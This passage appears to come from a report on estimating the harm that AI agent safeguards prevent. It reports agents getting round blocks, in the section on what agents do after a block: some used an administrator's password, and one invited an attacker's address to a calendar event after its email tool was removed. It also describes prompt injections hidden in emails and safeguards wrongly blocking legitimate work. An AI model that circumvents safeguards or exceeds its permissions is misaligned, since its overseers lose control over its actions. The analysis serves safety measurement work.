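*SysAdmin* (2026) uses human labels to correct yes-or-no verdicts. It tests whether agents seek power, and an AI judge flagged 51 runs across 2,800 tasks, or about 1.8%. Some flags were presumably false alarms, and the judge may have missed real cases. If $t$ is the share of real cases that a judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, the standard correction is

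$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{t - f}.$$

With invented values of $t = 80\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the true share would be 1.0%. With $f = 2\%$, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone could explain all the flags. So when harm is rare, a small error in measuring false alarms can completely change the conclusion. The same applies to panels that give only a yes-or-no answer on whether a blocked action would have done harm.

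### Rare disasters

The expected loss can be high even when the harm rate is low. Suppose each of the 26 expected harms would have cost $1,000, for a total of $26,000, and one blocked action in 10,000 would have caused a $10 million disaster. Among 1,000 blocked actions, that is only 0.1 expected disasters, but it adds $1 million to the expected loss, nearly 40 times as much as the 26 ordinary harms.

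Executed errors are little help in estimating such a risk. Even if 3,000 of them caused no disaster, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean an expected loss of $10 million. The panel's opinion may then be the best evidence available, although seed cases can't test it on events that have hardly ever happened.

This objection is right about money, but it doesn't justify the panel's estimate of 180 harms, because a rare disaster adds almost nothing to a *count* of harmful actions. A panel worried about disasters should estimate them separately, with a probability and a cost for each scenario, instead of raising the probability of harm for every deletion.

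Experts may also overlook disasters that develop over several steps. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used fixed rules to grade agents' actions on a seven-level severity scale, then had three AI judges grade the same runs. The judges agreed with the rules 86% to 97% of the time. But when an agent's harmful actions escalated, for example from sending out a file to deleting the original, all three judges graded only the worst single action and put the run two levels too low. A human panel that sees one blocked command at a time could make the same mistake.

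### New models and new permissions

Harm rates also go out of date. A company that starts letting its agents send emails can't learn much from past deletions about how often mistaken emails cause harm. A new model may also make fewer or different mistakes.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) shows how prediction can fail for a new model. Panels of language models estimated how often various AI agents succeeded on cybersecurity tests, and their average calibration error against the real results was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one of the tests, however, the largest error came where the agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Applying a harm rate from last year's models to a new model involves the same kind of extrapolation, although the panels predicted success rather than harm.

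After an upgrade, the company can often keep one of its two figures and measure only the other again. A new model mainly affects the share of mistakes that destroy something, while a new backup system mainly affects the share of that damage that nobody can undo. New permissions may change both. Until it has new data, the company should at least widen its range of estimates.

### Deliberate attacks

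A harm rate for accidental mistakes is likely to underestimate how often blocked attacks would have caused harm. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident may pick one that nobody needs, but an attacker who hides instructions in an email will aim for something valuable and can try again if the first attempt fails.

Attack results don't transfer easily between agents either. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests without a defence, attackers' hidden instructions succeeded in 48% of runs with GPT-4o mini and in none with three other models, so an average across the four wouldn't be accurate for any of them. The company should separate attacks from accidents in both its harm rates and its seed cases. If it can't tell whether a blocked action was an attack or an accident, it can calculate the averted harm both ways and report the range.

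### What the agent does after a block

If an agent finds a way around a safeguard, the safeguard prevents less harm than the blocked action would have done. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, for example, some agents used an administrator's password to make changes that their own account couldn't make. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed the agent's email tool, so the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead. The benchmark recorded a perfect defence because it checked only for emails.

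Agents often go on to do something acceptable, though. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines 13 cases in which a safeguard blocked an action that the user hadn't authorised. In 12 of them, the agent later took an authorised action that achieved what the user wanted. The safeguard also blocked nine legitimate actions, and the agent completed none of those tasks. Based on these few cases, an estimate should probably subtract the harm done by workarounds and count the legitimate work lost to wrong blocks. If workarounds would have caused a fifth of the 26 expected harms anyway, blocking prevented about 21.

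### Barriers that come later

The observed harm rate already reflects later protections, such as backups, just as hospital harm rates reflect continued monitoring of patients by staff. If 25 of every 100 executed deletions destroy important data and a backup restores it in 20 of those cases, the harm rate is 5%. This is the right rate for estimating how much harm a permission check prevents on a system with backups. Without backups, the rate would be 25%, so the same check would prevent five times as much harm.

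A panel that assumes there is no backup would estimate a 25% chance of harm, which could be correct for a deletion without one. The company should ask which protections the panel assumed before correcting its estimate. It also shouldn't multiply the observed 5% harm rate by the chance that a backup would fail, because the 5% already reflects the effect of backups.

The order matters most when a company adds up the benefits of several safeguards. If each team compares its own safeguard with no protection at all, the permission check is credited with preventing 25 losses per 100 deletions and the backup with preventing 20 of the same 25. The company then counts 45 prevented losses, although only 25 could have happened.
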